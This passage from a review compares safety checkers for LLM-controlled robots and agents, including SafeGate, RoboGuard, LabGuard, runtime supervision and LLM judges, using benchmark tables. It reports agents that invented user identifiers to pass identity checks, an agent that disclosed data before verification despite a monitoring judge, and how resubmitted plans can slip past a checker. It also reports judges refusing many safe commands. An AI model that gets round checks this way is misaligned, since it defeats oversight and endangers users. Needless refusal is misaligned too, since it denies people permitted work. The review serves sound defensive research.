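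Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt, and with two constraint-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard. They used 230 commands for manipulation, navigation and assistance:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
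| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot defer |

SafeGate and the two judges each stopped all 100 unsafe commands, but the judges also held up many safe ones, such as fetching a towel from a shelf. GPT-4o did much better than SafeGate on ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask for clarification.

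This benchmark covered only the hazard analysis, the templates and the decision rules, so the table is not evidence that the contracts and the solver work. The only results for those two are qualitative and come from robot trials.

RoboGuard's 39% in Obi and colleagues' test is far higher than the 2.3% in its own test, in which a wheeled robot faced seven kinds of deliberate misuse. Obi and colleagues' commands involve a much wider range of hazards, many of them accidental. RoboGuard also refused about a quarter of the safe commands in their test, but none of the ten in its own. None of these figures would predict how RoboGuard performs in a new setting.

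### Rules from a safety manual

Laboratories already have written rules, so LabGuard's language model only has to translate them. Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by rewording. They fine-tuned a small model on these examples to fill in the six fields. A compiler rejects any result that names an unknown substance or a condition it cannot implement, and turns the rest into monitors that pass, modify or block each action.

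They then tested the translator on rules from sources it had not seen in training, and ran the resulting monitors in simulation:

| Source of the formal rules | Conditions exactly right | Unsafe events | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before fine-tuning | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Fixed text patterns | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| LabGuard | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

Simple text patterns did better than the untrained model. LabGuard reduced unsafe events even though it got fewer than a quarter of the conditions exactly right, because the compiler supplies a ready-made check for each type of rule. Once the translator has identified a rule's type, substances and relevant actions, an error in the condition often does no harm.

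A separate test replayed 70 unsafe situations. LabGuard's rules caught 41, and rules labelled by people caught 54. Translation errors therefore account for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. The other 16 involved hazards for which LabGuard has no type of check, such as reactions that release heat, so a better translator would not catch them.

### Checks before and during execution

A check before execution cannot account for what changes afterwards. For example, the waste bottle may be empty when the checker approves the plan, but a colleague may pour bleach into it while the robot fetches the flask.

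*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes a separate layer that supervises an action from start to finish. The planner can only request *capability packages*, which declare their preconditions, expected results, required permissions, risk level and how to undo them. The layer can allow, modify or deny a request, or pass it to a person. While the action runs, the layer can also pause, stop or undo it, or hand over control.

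In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it let 22.2% of unsafe actions continue, compared with 100% without such supervision. It detected 61.3% of violations during execution, while an imitation of RoboGuard that filtered plans only before execution detected none.

The 61.3% is weak evidence about real robots, because the researchers set the sensitivity of the simulated detectors at 60% on average and the measured rate follows from that setting. The zero also follows from the design, because a filter that checks the environment only once cannot detect a later change. The real RoboGuard is somewhere between these two cases, since it writes new formulas as the map changes. In one trial, there were no grounds for restricting a robot's exploration until the robot found a person, and RoboGuard then blocked the plan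 to collide with them.

On Mars, engineers must do most of their checking in advance, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. NASA reports that its rover Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes planned by a generative model. The model, Anthropic's Claude, examined orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Human planners normally place these waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model also wrote the commands.

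Before sending the commands, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, confirming that the commands were compatible with the flight software. During the drives, the rover still assessed possible paths between the waypoints itself. A language model's plan can therefore pass the checks of a real mission, but two drives are too few to estimate how often such plans would fail.

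### Harm from permitted steps

A robot can cause harm through a series of actions that are each permitted. Suppose an emergency exit is 1.2 metres wide, 0.8 metres of it must stay free, and a rule forbids the robot from placing anything wider than 0.4 metres in front of it. The rule permits a 0.3-metre box, which leaves 0.9 metres free, and then a second one beside it, which leaves only 0.6 metres. A rule about the resulting state, G(freewidth ≥ 0.8), would block the second box, provided the robot measures the free width.

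Obi and colleagues simulated 30 household scenarios in which the danger came from a combination of harmless elements, from missing information or from the state the robot left behind. RoboGuard authorised 28 of them and SafeGate authorised none. Since all 30 were hazardous, a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

A planner may also find another way to the same harm after a checker blocks the first. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies and describe one in which guards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service software. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents invented user identifiers to pass identity checks and tried other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and of software, but a robot that returns rejected plans for revision has the same loop.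 If a checker misses 5% of unsafe plans and the planner submits ten that differ enough to be independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A limit on the number of attempts, like SafeGate's, reduces this risk.

Rules also fail when a symbol does not match the world. If the record wrongly lists water in the waste bottle, the checker permits pouring in the acid. The sticking drill switch caused the same kind of error, but a robot that takes open-ended commands depends on many more symbols, most from learned detectors. RoboGuard likewise needs an accurate map. For an unlabelled bottle, the cautious choice is to treat the contents as unknown and block the pour. A PLEXIL precondition does not block an action on "unknown" by default.

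### When the model writes its own rules

RoboGuard's planner and its rule-writing model both used GPT-4o. The rule writer does not receive the user's prompt, so a deceptive prompt cannot directly affect the rules it writes. This separation does not help if both models miss the same hazard. For example, if GPT-4o does not associate a hammer with injury, the planner may plan to fetch the hammer and the rule writer may omit the rule against it.

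The other systems give the model different amounts of control. LabGuard's model translates rules that people wrote. SafeGate's model chooses which hazards to report, and a hazard it leaves out gets no template, even if the library contains a suitable one. RoboSafe's model writes new conditions as the robot works and stores them for later use. The system keeps only conditions that run without errors, but these can still forbid the wrong thing.

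As a precaution, engineers can let the model add prohibitions but never remove or weaken those that people wrote. A bad new rule then mostly causes unnecessary refusals. It can still be dangerous if it blocks an action needed to end a hazard, such as turning off the stove, so engineers should exempt these actions or have a person review each new rule.

### Formal rules or a second model as judge

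A simpler design uses a second language model, instead of formulas, to judge each plan. This model needs no list of symbols or hazard templates, so it can respond to situations nobody anticipated. Developers can also write its rules in plain language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that automatically amending one such set of rules raised its agreement with a safety benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

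Research cited in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) found that simple additions to a text can inflate a language-model judge's scores. By contrast, checking a plan against a formula always produces the same verdict for the same plan and recorded state, and an engineer can see which rule caused it.

Formulas also work well for enforcing the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that disclosed an order before confirming the customer's identity, even though a judge called DynaGuard was supervising it. The paper's own system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against temporal rules while the model is still generating it, and makes the model generate a different one if the call would break a rule.

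Three studies compare the two approaches directly. The first examines SafeGate, which is only partly formal because it uses a language model to find the hazards and fixed rules to make the decision.

| Study | What the figure measures | Model as judge | Formal or fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obi and colleagues | safe robot commands accepted | 51.8% (GPT-4o) | 92.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues | compliance of open-weight software agents with a policy | 73.8% | 100% |
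| Ramani and colleagues | correct verdicts on short plans by GPT-5 | 99.6% | 95.9% |

The third comparison, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 was better at deciding whether a plan was valid by itself than by translating the plan and its goal into a formal model for the checker NuSMV. The translation method's 95.9% accuracy excludes the 6.87% of cases in which the translation was unusable, and falls to 89% if these count as errors. Some translations also passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

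The results probably differ mainly because of how often formal descriptions have to be written. Agent-C's developers write each policy once and the system enforces it on every call, so the design guarantees 100% compliance if the formulas match the policy. GPT-5 had to formalise every plan from scratch and could make a mistake each time. Formal rules therefore suit hazards that recur and that people can describe carefully in advance, such as acid and bleach.

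Language-model judges do less well when a plan's quality is hard to see from its description. *Lean4Agent* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts on workflows with proofs in the language Lean. The verdicts largely matched the proofs on workflows for understanding papers. On software tasks, they were a poor match for both the proofs and the workflows' actual performance.

A robot can be designed to act only when both the formal rules and the judge approve a command. It then refuses at least as many safe commands as the stricter of the two would alone. With GPT-4o as the judge in Obi and colleagues' test, that would be at least 48% of safe commands. Newer judges may be less cautious. Developers can also reduce these refusals by calling the judge only when no formal rule covers the command.
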